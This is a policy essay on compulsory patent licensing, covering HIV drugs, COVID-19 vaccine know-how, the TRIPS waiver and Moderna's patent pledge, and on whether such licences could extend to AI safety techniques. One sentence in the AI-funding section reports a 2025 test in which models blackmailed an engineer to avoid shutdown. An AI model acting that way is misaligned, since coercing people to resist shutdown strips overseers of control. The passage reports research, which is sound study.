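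The Medicines Patent Pool negotiates each licence once for many countries, so a small country that could never have bargained with a drug company gets the same licence as its larger neighbours. The pool also publishes the full text of its licences and keeps a database showing which medicines are patented in which countries. By the end of 2017, its HIV licences covered countries where 87 to 91 per cent of adults with HIV in the developing world lived. It has since expanded to other essential medicines, but only gradually, and its first licence for a non-infectious disease, a form of leukaemia, came in 2022.

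Mermelstein and Stevens found eight studies of voluntary licensing, most of them about the Medicines Patent Pool. In the most careful comparison, Galasso and Schankerman compared medicines in the pool with medicines the pool had tried and failed to obtain. Being in the pool made it more than five times as likely that a generic firm had a licence for a given country. The effect on launches was much weaker, probably because firms took licences for the whole list of countries and then sold only where they expected enough customers.

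Wang estimated that between 2010 and 2017 the pool's HIV licences were worth $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion to buyers and $181 million to manufacturers, while the pool cost $33 million to run. Simmons and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect on patients, finding that voluntary licences for hepatitis C drugs, some through the pool and some directly from companies, led to about 54 more people starting treatment for every 1,000 diagnosed. The pool's model of its dolutegravir licence predicts 151,839 fewer deaths by 2032, but this estimate is much less certain, with a range of about 35,000 to 313,000.

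These results are encouraging, but companies choose which drugs to put in the pool and which countries to include, and they often leave out middle-income countries where they can charge more, such as Thailand and Malaysia. Liu argues that companies are more willing to join when a compulsory licence is a real possibility. A firm with a licence from the pool may also be able to supply an excluded country once that country's government issues a compulsory licence, because the patent no longer blocks sales there.

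### When a licence worked

In the cases where a compulsory licence lowered prices, the government knew which patents to override, other firms could copy the product, at least one of them was able and willing to make it, and the government could withstand political pressure. This is an interpretation of the cases, and no study has tested the four conditions together.

The patents on a medicine can be hard to find. Baker explains that companies often file many patents on one medicine, covering its dose, formulation and manufacturing process, and that the applications need not give the medicine's ordinary name. A firm that misses one risks a lawsuit. Governments have an advantage because TRIPS lets them authorise public non-commercial use without first searching for every patent.

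Most of the licensed drugs were pills whose active ingredients a competent chemist can analyse and reproduce, although even efavirenz took Brazil's state laboratory almost two years to copy. Medicines are much harder to copy when they depend on living cells or on manufacturing steps that the owner keeps secret, as companies later found with COVID-19 vaccines. Yet of the 15 countries whose laws Baker and colleagues compared, only Turkey requires the patent owner to share the information a licensee needs.

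A willing manufacturer also needs enough customers. *The politics behind the implementation of the WTO Paragraph 6 Decision* (Esmail and Kohler, 2012) reports that Canada issued 613 compulsory licences from 1969 to 1992 to make or import medicines for its own population, and that a generic industry grew up around them. Apotex came out of that industry, but Rwanda's order was too small and too slow to interest a profit-seeking firm. Weber and Mills cite the legal scholar Heinz Klug, who found that a drug's price falls by 70 to 90 per cent only when three or more generic firms compete to supply it.

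Political pressure may explain why middle-income countries have issued most of the licences, though they are also more likely to have factories. Thailand could withstand losing duty-free access for three products, but a country that depends on foreign aid for much of its health budget might not take the risk. The Biden administration announced in 2023 that it would stop criticising countries for lawful licences, but this doesn't bind later presidents. The United States has much less to fear because, as Dunn and colleagues point out, its law lets government contractors use any American patent, in any field, without asking or telling the owner.

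## Vaccine know-how and the limits of patent licences

Brazil's state laboratory needed almost two years to copy efavirenz, an ordinary pill, after the government overrode the patent. The COVID-19 vaccines were much harder to copy because their makers had not published much of the necessary know-how. The vaccines are therefore the closest medical parallel to AI, where companies also keep many of their most useful methods private and rely on staff who know how to apply them.

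### Copying a pill and copying a vaccine

The active ingredient of a pill like efavirenz is a small molecule. The patent describes the molecule and at least one way of making it, and a chemist can buy the pill, analyse it and check that a copy contains the same molecule. Regulators then let the copier skip most of the trials. If tests in a few dozen healthy volunteers show that both versions deliver the same amount of the drug into the blood at the same rate, the regulator accepts the original maker's evidence that the drug works.

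An mRNA vaccine uses messenger RNA to carry genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. The body's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. In March 2021 scientists at Stanford University read the instructions in the Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech vaccines from drops left in used vials and posted the sequences online. Patents reveal other parts of the design. The law firm Goodwin's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025) describes a Moderna patent on replacing every uracil, one of the four chemical letters of RNA, with a modified version that makes the molecule more stable.

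Manufacturing the vaccine is the hard part. A factory has to make the RNA with enzymes, remove fragments that would cause inflammation, and mix the remaining RNA with four kinds of fatty molecule so quickly that they form tiny particles around it. A small change in mixing speed or acidity can produce particles that look right but work badly. The maker finds the right settings through many failed batches and records them in its own files.

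| | Generic pill | Copy of an mRNA vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifying the product** | Chemists can analyse a pill from any pharmacy | Scientists can read the RNA from a vial, but not how the factory made it |
| **Manufacture** | Chemical reactions that many firms can run | Enzymes, purification and fast mixing, at settings the maker keeps secret |
| **Materials** | Mostly chemicals that many firms sell | Special lipids, enzymes and modified RNA letters, which few firms supplied in 2021 |
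| **Approval** | A short comparison in volunteers | New trials, or access to the first maker's data |

Approval is harder because no simple laboratory test can prove that two such vaccines are the same. Regulators judge the manufacturing process along with the product, so a company that copies a vaccine using its own process needs its own trials. These can be smaller than the original trials because researchers can compare the antibody levels the new vaccine produces with those from an approved one, but they still take months.

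### The TRIPS waiver

*Compulsory licensing* (Davies, 2022) cites a February 2021 report that high-income countries, with 16 per cent of the world's people, had bought 60 per cent of the COVID-19 vaccine supply. India and South Africa had expected something like this, and in October 2020 they asked the WTO to suspend the TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for COVID-19 products until most of the world had been vaccinated. Any country could then have let its firms copy those products without a licence, and no other member could have brought a complaint.

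Even this broad proposal would have done little about know-how. It would have freed governments from their duty to protect trade secrets, so a country could have allowed a local firm to use a leaked recipe. But it would not have required Moderna or Pfizer to share their recipes.

Britain, Switzerland and the United States opposed the waiver, and a common argument against it was that countries could already issue compulsory licences. Davies thinks the export procedure in Article 31*bis* works poorly for vaccines. An importing country has to fix its order in advance, although an epidemic can change its needs within weeks. Making a copy look different from the original is also harder with a vial of liquid than with a pill.

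Bolivia still tried the procedure in 2021, when it arranged to buy 15 million doses of a copy of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine from Biolyse, a small Canadian company. This was not an mRNA vaccine. Canada never added it to the list of products that firms may export under a compulsory licence, a step that had taken nine months for Rwanda's HIV pills, and Bolivia received no doses from Biolyse.

The United States unexpectedly backed negotiating a waiver for vaccines in May 2021. The WTO's decision in June 2022 was much narrower than the original proposal, covering only vaccine patents. For five years, a developing country may authorise a firm to use those patents without first negotiating with the owner, and the firm may export any amount of its output to other eligible countries. *Reigniting the Spirit of the Doha Declaration* (Thrasher, 2024) concludes that the decision did little more than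 clarify existing flexibilities, though it removed some red tape for exports.

WTO members had given themselves six months to decide whether to extend the decision on vaccine patents to tests and treatments. They missed that deadline, and the United States then asked its trade commission to study the question, which took ten months. Ministers met in early 2024 but did not agree on an extension. By then, no government had told the WTO that it was using the original decision.

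Thrasher counts only three compulsory licences issued anywhere during the pandemic. Opponents of the extension used such figures to argue that the flexibilities were either useless or already sufficient. Thrasher, who supported the extension, blames political pressure and complicated procedures for the low number. Timing explains at least as much in the case of the 2022 decision. Some rich countries were throwing vaccine away in the summer of 2021, and by the time of the decision the following June, a government had little reason to start a factory to make more.

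### The WHO's pool and the mRNA hub

The World Health Organization (WHO) had meanwhile tried to get companies to share voluntarily. In May 2020 it launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), which the Costa Rican government had proposed. Owners would contribute patents, know-how and data, and manufacturers anywhere could apply to use them. Before the pool opened, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had called the idea nonsense and dangerous.

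C-TAP received its first licence in November 2021, for an antibody test from Spain's national research council. In May 2022 the US National Institutes of Health added 11 technologies, including a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein that several vaccines depend on. The Taiwanese company Medigen contributed the first complete vaccine in August 2023, three months after the WHO declared the emergency over. No maker of a leading vaccine contributed, and the WHO replaced the pool in 2024.

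The Medicines Patent Pool has had more success because it asks companies to license their patents, which they can do in poor countries while still enforcing them in rich ones. Moderna and BioNTech would have had to share a process they hoped to use for many other vaccines, so it isn't surprising that they didn't take part.

The WHO then backed an attempt to rebuild the process without help from Moderna, Pfizer or BioNTech. In June 2021 it chose a group of South African organisations to run an mRNA hub, which would develop a vaccine and teach manufacturers in other countries to make it. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, took on the development. It copied Moderna's vaccine, partly because more was publicly known about it and partly because Moderna had said it would not enforce its patents during the pandemic.

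Afrigen announced in February 2022 that it had made the vaccine at laboratory scale, less than eight months after the hub's launch. The whole programme, which included 15 partner manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries, had a budget of roughly $100 million over five years. So a determined group could recover a good deal of unpublished know-how from the scientific literature at modest cost. But Afrigen still had to scale up from a few laboratory batches to millions of reliable doses, meet the standards for making medicines for people, and run trials. No vaccine from the hub reached the public before the emergency ended in May 2023, and its partners turned to other diseases.

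### Moderna's pledge

In October 2020, before any regulator in Europe or the United States had authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, Moderna published the statement that Afrigen later relied on. It said that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against anyone making vaccines to combat the pandemic. It also offered to license its patents for the period after the pandemic.

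In March 2022 Moderna changed its position and promised never to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies making vaccines solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It expected manufacturers supplying anywhere else to take a licence on commercial terms. South Africa is not one of the 92, so under the new wording a factory in Cape Town could make the vaccine for Kenya without a licence, but would be expected to take one to supply South Africa.

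That September, Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in England, claiming that their vaccine infringed two of its patents. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge protected them until the WHO declared the emergency over. The High Court of Justice's 2024 ruling in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* was the first in the world on the scope of the pledge, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Moderna claimed that its pledge had never covered Pfizer and BioNTech because they already had a vaccine in development and contracts to supply it. Mr Justice Richards disagreed, because the pledge applied to everybody making vaccines against the pandemic and made no exception for those who had already started. He also rejected Moderna's argument that the pandemic had ended country by country as supplies became plentiful, which would have meant that it ended in Britain in July 2021. He thought a reasonable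 reader would understand a pandemic as a global problem. But he found that the pledge gave no reliable way to work out when it would end.

Pfizer and BioNTech still lost on the main question, whether Moderna could withdraw the pledge. The pledge ended with a disclaimer of the kind American companies include to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. In it, Moderna classed the statement about patents as "forward-looking" and warned that such statements were "neither promises nor guarantees". The judge decided that manufacturers should have read this as reserving the right to withdraw. He also found no contract, because Moderna had made no offer in the legal sense and Pfizer and BioNTech had given nothing in return. The two companies accepted that they had not relied on the pledge when making their vaccine. The judge concluded that they had Moderna's consent only from 8 October 2020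 to 7 March 2022.

A separate judgment found one of the patents, on the modified uracil, valid and infringed, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the challenge to its validity in *ModernaTX -v- Pfizer and others* (2025). Moderna is seeking damages on sales after 8 March 2022 but is not trying to take the rival vaccine off the market, according to JUVE Patent's *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*. A court in Düsseldorf also ruled for Moderna in March 2025, and Pfizer and BioNTech appealed.

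The judge thought the pledge was still useful, because a manufacturer that needed certainty would have known that Moderna was likely to agree to a proper contract. That is fair, but it makes the pledge more like an invitation to negotiate than a permission. Suppose a firm in Senegal had read it in October 2020 and spent two years building a factory to supply West Africa and Europe. It would have lost its protection for European sales seven months before the factory opened. The firm would have had a better case than Pfizer and BioNTech because it had relied on the pledge, but the closing paragraph would have counted against it too. Anyone planning to rely on a patent pledge, including the one OpenAI has made about its own patents, should check whether the owner can withdraw it and how much notice it must give.

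### Patents, know-how and factories

People who think patents were the main obstacle can point to the weakness of Moderna's pledge. Few investors would pay for a factory if a competitor could sue as soon as it was running. Davies argues that exclusive rights limited production to the owners and their chosen licensees while the owners could not meet demand. The hub's quick progress also suggests that missing know-how would have delayed other manufacturers but not stopped them. Patents may also have helped keep the know-how private, because an owner that can block every copy has less reason to sell it.

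Moderna's pledge amounted to a free patent licence for 17 months in the worst part of the pandemic, yet no one brought a copy of its vaccine to market. Pfizer's vaccine needed 280 materials and components from suppliers in 19 countries, by the company's count. Even with the recipe and the owner's help, the American contractor Emergent BioSolutions ruined about 15 million doses' worth of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in early 2021 by contaminating it with ingredients from another vaccine. But production could start quickly when the owner brought its know-how to an experienced factory. BioNTech agreed to buy a plant in Marburg, Germany, in September 2020 and was making vaccine there the following February.

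Manufacturers also need buyers. In 2022 the South African company Aspen, which already had the know-how and a working factory, got permission to sell the Johnson & Johnson vaccine under its own brand. It received no orders because the shortage had passed and international buyers had other suppliers.

For mRNA vaccines in 2021, the second explanation fits the evidence better. A patent waiver in October 2020 would probably have led to few extra vaccinations over the following year, though it might have persuaded more firms to start the slow work that Afrigen began. Antiviral pills were different because generic firms could copy Pfizer's Paxlovid in the usual way. In November 2021 Pfizer licensed it through the Medicines Patent Pool for 95 countries, leaving out many middle-income ones. A patent waiver could have helped the excluded countries, but the WTO limited its decision to vaccines, for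 which patents mattered least.

### Compulsory licences for trade secrets

If know-how was the obstacle, governments might do better to license know-how. The legal scholars Olga Gurgula and John Hull proposed in 2021 that compulsory licences should be able to cover trade secrets as well as patents, and the American scholars David Levine and Joshua Sarnoff have also argued for compelling companies to share trade secrets. Medicines Law & Policy drafted a clause on know-how and trade secrets for the WHO's pandemic treaty because the drafts then in circulation had none.

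Such a licence could work as follows. A government licenses the patents on a vaccine to a local manufacturer, which can't make the vaccine from the patents alone. The government then orders the patent owner to hand over its batch records, quality tests and list of suppliers. The government may already have some of this information, since companies must describe their manufacturing process to the medicines regulator. The owner's engineers train the manufacturer's staff for a fixed period, and the owner receives a fee. The manufacturer must keep the information confidential and may use it only for that vaccine.

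TRIPS has no procedure for forcing a company to share trade secrets, but supporters argue that it doesn't forbid doing so. They say Article 39 is aimed at dishonest conduct, and that a manufacturer is not acting dishonestly if it receives secrets under a court-supervised order, pays for them and keeps them confidential. No WTO panel has ruled on that argument. Competition law offers a partial precedent. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their servers work with Windows, although Microsoft objected that the information was secret. A court upheld the order, but the Commission did not accept that Microsoft had complied until October 2007, more than three years later, which would be too late in a pandemic.

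The most serious objection is that nobody can take back a disclosed secret. A patent owner regains its full rights when a compulsory licence expires, but a manufacturer's engineers can't forget what they have learned. A leak could also cost the owner much more than the licensed product is worth, because a company uses the same mRNA process for influenza and cancer vaccines.

Supporters reply that governments could choose manufacturers with a good record of keeping secrets, limit access to named employees, require the return of all documents, and impose heavy penalties for leaks. Governments could also promise to compensate the owner if a leak happened anyway. These measures would reduce the risk, but it would still grow with each additional licensee. If each licensee had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of leaking the process in any year, the chance of at least one leak over three years would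 be about 14 per cent with one licensee, 37 per cent with three and 79 per cent with ten. Having fewer licensees would lower this risk, but drug prices usually fall furthest when at least three generic firms compete.

A government can make a company hand over its files, but it's much harder to make reluctant engineers teach well. The government could withhold part of the fee until the new factory produces its first good batch, which would give the owner a reason to help but wouldn't guarantee it. Compulsory licensing of secrets therefore seems most useful as a threat that makes a voluntary deal more likely, and the law has to be in place before the emergency for that threat to work.

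### The EU regulation and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments have passed up two chances to adopt such a law. The first came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which lets the European Commission issue one compulsory licence for the whole Union during a declared crisis. The regulation entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Access to inventions in EU emergencies* (2026). The Commission may issue a licence only as a last resort, and the licence ends automatically when the crisis does.

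The licence covers patents, patent applications and some related rights. Under Article 2(3), the regulation "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets", and a recital, part of the explanatory introduction, extends this to undisclosed know-how. Preiss (2025), in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU’s agreement on crisis licensing bill*, called the final text a win for companies like Pfizer and Moderna. ECTA (2026), an association of European intellectual property lawyers, notes that the binding article mentions only trade secrets and not know-how. This probably leaves very little room to require companies to disclose know-how, since valuable unpublished know-how will normally qualify as a trade secret.

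The regulation deals better with trial data. According to another recital, exclusive rights over the data could make a compulsory licence useless, so EU medicines law should suspend those rights for the licensee. A regulator could then rely on the first maker's trials when judging the copy, without showing the licensee the files. But the Commission may license only a firm with the capacity to use the invention "swiftly". In 2021, few firms in Europe without the owner's know-how would have qualified to make an mRNA vaccine.

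The second chance was the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. The negotiations almost failed over know-how. By the morning of 12 April, after 24 hours of continuous talks, the article on technology transfer was the only one still in dispute, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). Some countries wanted a way to compel access to manufacturing know-how in a crisis, and others wanted all sharing to be voluntary. They settled the dispute four days later with a footnote that defines "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", without affecting countries' other treaty rights and duties (WHO, 2025). Third World Resurgence notes that the phrase qualifies every reference to technology transfer in the agreement, and doubts that poorer countries can build up production on that basis.

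Governments kept more leverage over research they pay for. Article 9 requires them to adopt policies on the terms of publicly funded research. Those terms may include licences for manufacturers in developing countries and access to the technology. A government that writes such terms into a grant doesn't need a compulsory licence later, because the company has already agreed. The article lets each government choose its terms, so a weak policy would comply.

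The agreement's unfinished annex on sharing pathogens may give poorer countries something to bargain with. Vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences of new viruses, often from countries that can't make vaccines. Under the annex, those countries would share them quickly, and manufacturers would provide benefits such as vaccines in return. Manufacturers would sign binding contracts with the WHO, which could include licences or technology transfer. They could then share know-how as part of a trade instead of being forced to. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that African countries and the EU have proposed rival models, and that negotiators still disagree on whether to write full standard contracts into the annex or only minimum requirements.

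In May 2026 the members gave themselves another year to finalize the annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed in November that they aimed to finish by May 2027. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The United States, where Pfizer and Moderna are based, left the negotiations in January 2025.

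## Do compulsory licences reduce innovation?

When Brazil overrode Merck's patent on efavirenz in 2007, the company called the licence an "expropriation of intellectual property" that would hurt patients who needed new treatments. Drug makers often respond to compulsory licences by arguing that companies will invest less if they expect governments to override their patents, so there will be fewer new drugs to license. The case for keeping AI safety research proprietary depends on the same claim. Economists have tested it on chemicals, electronics and drugs, and the results differ between industries.

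### Why the claim is hard to test

Governments choose to license expensive drugs that many people need and that another manufacturer can already make, so the licensed drugs aren't a random sample. If research on HIV drugs had slowed after 2007, the licences might have been the reason, or the existing drugs might have become so good that companies saw less to gain from new ones. Brazil's savings were also too small to have a noticeable effect on the research budget of a company like Merck.

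A licence can also increase innovation, because it lets other firms use the invention and improve on it. A study therefore has to count their research as well as the owner's.

To measure the effect, economists look for events in which a government or court overrode patents for reasons that had little to do with the research prospects of the affected fields. They compare patenting in those fields and in similar unaffected ones, before and after the event. If patenting rises by six patents a year in the affected fields and by two in the others, the estimated effect is four more patents a year. This method works only if patenting would otherwise have grown by the same amount in both groups.

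### German patents after the First World War

In October 1917 the US Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents to help the war effort. A week before the armistice, Congress amended it to confiscate all those patents. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms at below-market rates.

In *Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms licensed at least one enemy patent with about 6,900 in which they licensed none. After the war, American inventors produced about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed field than in the others, where the average was around 0.6. Moser and Voena estimate an overall increase of 20 per cent.

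The firms licensed only 727 of the 4,500 or more confiscated chemical patents, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and Voena repeated the analysis using the number of patents that firms could have licensed in each field, and got similar results. They also found no effect on French inventors, who could not use the licences.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, probably because firms first had to learn to make the products. In trials for a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from the confiscated German patents. The German company BASF had left critical details out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce it. A similar lack of know-how delayed copies of the COVID-19 vaccines.

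The claim about incentives, however, concerns the people who lost control of their patents. In *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017) examined German inventors' later patenting. In the 101 fields where American firms had licensed German patents, German inventors' applications rose from 10.77 a year per field before 1918 to 16.49 afterwards. In the 111 other fields, they rose from 5.05 to 5.54. After controlling for other influences, such as changes in foreign inventors' patenting, Baten and colleagues estimated that licensing had raised German patenting by 28 per cent.

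Not all the extra patents were valuable. Their 2015 working paper suggests that German firms filed some of them for strategic reasons. The increase was 17 per cent for patents that owners thought worth renewing for at least five years. The increase was largest in fields that had previously had little competition, so the threat of new rivals may have pushed the German firms to invent more.

This is good evidence that losing patents need not discourage their owners. But the German firms lost only their American patents, and they were soon selling and patenting in the United States again. They could also treat the confiscation as a consequence of losing a war, whereas companies would have much more reason to expect another licence from a government that issued them routinely. Patenting may also have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918, in which case licensing caused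 less of the increase.

### The Bell System

The Bell System, run by the American Telephone & Telegraph company, controlled nearly all of the American telephone network in the 1950s and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. In January 1956 it settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. The settlement, a consent decree, covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force.

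*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares Bell's patents with other companies' patents of the same age, in the same technology and with the same number of earlier citations. A new patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so citations roughly measure how much later work an invention leads to. In the 2017 version of the paper, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 per cent more often after the decree than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 per cent among young, small companies and individual inventors, and 6 per cent among everyone else.

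Three companies did not benefit from the decree because they already had their own agreements with Bell, and they didn't cite Bell's patents any more often. Foreign companies could use the patents but didn't receive the technical assistance that American firms got, and their citations rose less. The extra citations lasted until about 1961, roughly when the patents expired, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021).

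Innovation didn't increase in telecommunications, the market the government had wanted to open. Bell's local companies refused to connect telephones that Bell's own factory hadn't made, so a rival with free access to the patents still had nowhere to sell its phones. The same could happen with a safety technique that only works inside a model one company runs on its own servers.

Bell cited its own patents a little less after the decree, but other companies' citations of them rose by more than three times that amount. Bell's research staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. However, Bell was unusual because regulators set its prices to give it a fair return on its costs, so it had little reason to cut research. It could also still charge reasonable fees for patents published after the decree.

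By early 1955 Bell probably knew roughly what the settlement would require, and it began delaying its applications at the patent office so that new patents would be issued after the cut-off date for free licences. A company that expects a compulsory licence can change what it patents and when, and an AI developer could choose not to patent at all.

### Patents that courts strike down

*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) estimates how striking down a patent affects later research. It uses cases from an American appeals court where a computer assigns three judges at random to each case. Some judges strike down patents more often than others, so a patent's survival depends partly on chance, which makes the cases close to an experiment.

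Citations to a patent rose by about 50 per cent on average after a court struck it down. The increase began only after two years, so publicity from the case doesn't explain it, and it was concentrated in a small number of patents. Striking down a patent led to more follow-on invention in computing, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. This happened only when a large company had owned the patent, and small firms produced the additional inventions.

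Galasso and Schankerman attribute this to failed bargaining. To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose a follow-on product costs 10 to develop and will be worth either 12 or 18, and the patent owner can't tell which. If the owner charges 2 for a licence, every developer will accept. If it charges 8, only those with the more valuable products will. When half of the products are worth 18, the owner earns 4 on average by charging 8 and only 2 by charging 2. It therefore charges 8, and the half of the products worth 12 are never developed.

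Without a patent on the original invention, developers wouldn't need a licence, but each might hold back for fear that a rival would finish first and patent the product. With two possible developers per product, about 77 per cent of the products would appear in the model, so in this example the patent blocks innovation. But if only one product in five were worth 18, the patent owner would earn more by charging 2 for a licence. Every product would then appear, compared with 64 per cent without the patent.

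This helps to explain the difference between computing and drugs. A phone or computer uses hundreds of inventions with many owners, and a small firm may have to negotiate with several of them. A drug may have many patents too, but one company usually owns the important ones. AI looks more like computing, because developers combine methods from many places. Compulsory licences for patented AI safety techniques might therefore well increase follow-on work.

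However, the patent owners in these cases had already made their inventions, encouraged by the prospect of a patent. Galasso and Schankerman warn that removing a patent afterwards is different from never granting one, because companies that expected no patent might have chosen different research. Small companies also use patents to attract investors.

### Evidence of harm

Gaessler and Wagner (2022), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, compared drugs that lost a patent during clinical trials, before the company had finished investing, with other drugs at the same stage. The companies still had exclusive rights over their trial data for a period, so losing the patent shortened their protection without ending it.

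One year less of exclusive sales reduced a drug candidate's chance of reaching the market by about 16 per cent, according to a summary, published by the Berlin School of Economics, of data on 1,769 candidates. A candidate with a 50 per cent chance of success would drop to about 42 per cent. The effect came mostly from large companies and from patents lost early in development, when most of the spending was still to come.

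This is the best evidence for the drug companies' warning, and it fits the American court cases. Losing a drug patent discourages the owner and does little to help other inventors. In computing, it helps other inventors, but neither the Bell study nor the court study shows how much it would discourage an unregulated owner that expected to lose its patent.

A compulsory licence usually costs the owner less than losing the patent, because the owner still receives a fee and keeps its rights abroad. If a country accounts for 2 per cent of a drug's worldwide sales, a licence there can't cost the owner more than 2 per cent of its income from the drug, unless cheap copies are sold abroad or other governments issue licences too. Companies worry a lot that other governments will do so, which is one reason they fight licences in small markets.

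### Research for poor countries

If patents in poor countries encourage companies to work on those countries' diseases, a compulsory licence there could reduce research that nobody else will do. *Pharmaceutical Investments Before and After TRIPS* (Kyle and McGahan, 2012) tests whether companies ran more clinical trials for a disease once the countries that suffered from it had patents. The comparison was possible because countries adopted the TRIPS rules at different times and have different diseases.

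Patents in rich countries were associated with more research into the diseases common there. Patents in poor countries were not associated with more research into neglected diseases, which kill mostly people in poor countries. The 2011 version of the paper covers the years up to 2006, so it can't rule out a later response. These are associations, and other changes in these countries may have affected research.

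The likely explanation is that even with a patent, a company can charge only what buyers can pay. Kyle and McGahan cite an estimate that developing a new drug in the 1990s cost $400 million to $500 million. If a million patients could each pay $20 for a cure, a monopoly would bring in only $20 million. Compulsory licences in the poorest countries therefore probably have little effect on research. The argument is weaker for middle-income countries such as Brazil and Thailand, where drug companies earn significant money.

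The test for dangerous medical advice in poor countries' languages would also be unprofitable under even the strongest patent, because its users can't cover the cost of developing it.

### Who pays for AI safety research

How far these findings apply to AI safety depends on why people fund the research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It considers three commercial reasons each company might have for each kind of work: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. The table shows seven of the paper's eleven areas.

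| Area | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| **Better use of human feedback in training** | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| **Interpretability (working out how a model reasons)** | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help meet rules on explaining decisions |
| **Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks** | 10 | Lets companies sell AI for high-stakes uses |
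| **Safety evaluations** | 9 | Satisfies regulators, but companies gain from easy tests |
| **Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start)** | 2 | Slow and speculative, and the result may be less capable |
| **Deliberately building misaligned models to study them** | 1 | May alarm the public and invite regulation or lawsuits |
| **Safety of interactions between AI systems** | 0 | Hard to say whose system caused a failure |

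The count covers only published papers, so it probably understates work on robustness, which companies may keep secret to avoid helping attackers. The search also missed some relevant work, including some by DeepMind on interactions between AI systems. The values of the people who run the companies may explain why Anthropic published most of the interpretability papers, but Delaney and colleagues did not consider those values.

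They expected the last three areas in the table to make slow progress without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. They also predicted that companies would study power-seeking in models once it began to appear. Anthropic's 2025 test, in which models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, fits that prediction.

Public and philanthropic funders have put money into some of the gaps in AI safety research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into one safety-by-design approach, which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system's risk is below a set level. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Anthropic among its backers. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research the same year.

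The companies' own spending is harder to estimate. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. She thought investment in these roles looked negligible beside the money spent on making models more powerful. Olson is a columnist, and her estimate depends on which jobs count as safety work. Company budgets can also change quickly. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

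### Does the money depend on exclusive rights?

Governments and philanthropies don't expect to earn back their funding from sales, so that funding doesn't depend on exclusive rights. A compulsory licence for a safety technique would give them no reason to spend less.

Companies' spending on safety research only sometimes depends on exclusive rights. A company that has to satisfy a safety regulation needs a method that works, even if its rivals have it too. A method that makes a chatbot more useful is still worth having if rivals copy it, although the company loses its lead. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training AI on human preferences in 2017. Their competitors adopted it, and improving the use of human feedback was still the companies' largest area of published safety work in 2022 to 2024. This is only one example, but it shows that companies can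 keep funding safety research after giving the original method away.

A compulsory licence that gives a company's training method to its rivals removes some of the reputational reward for having the safer assistant. The company would still get credit for developing the method, and customers might still trust it more, but it would have less reason to spend heavily. This could matter for expensive methods with little other commercial benefit.

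Income from the models themselves also pays for safety research, as OpenAI said of GPT-3. If governments could make developers license their most valuable models to competitors, that income might fall, and safety budgets could fall too. A licence that covered only a monitoring classifier or a training method would not affect most of that income.

Small companies that sell safety tools probably have the most to lose. Like a drug company with one drug, a start-up whose only product is a patented monitoring tool has no other income, and it may have raised money on the strength of the patent. A government could protect such firms by paying a generous fee for the licence, or by buying the tool for every public service. Research on interactions between AI systems may not lead to a product, so its funding has to come from somebody who doesn't need to sell one.

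## Could a compulsory licence reach model weights or safety techniques?

Article 31 of TRIPS lets governments issue compulsory licences only for patented inventions, and it is doubtful that model weights can be patented. Some companies hold patents on safety techniques, but OpenAI's, the best documented, are mostly American and have no force in the health ministry's country. Where a patent did apply, overriding it would probably do less harm to research than overriding a drug patent.

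### Rights over model weights

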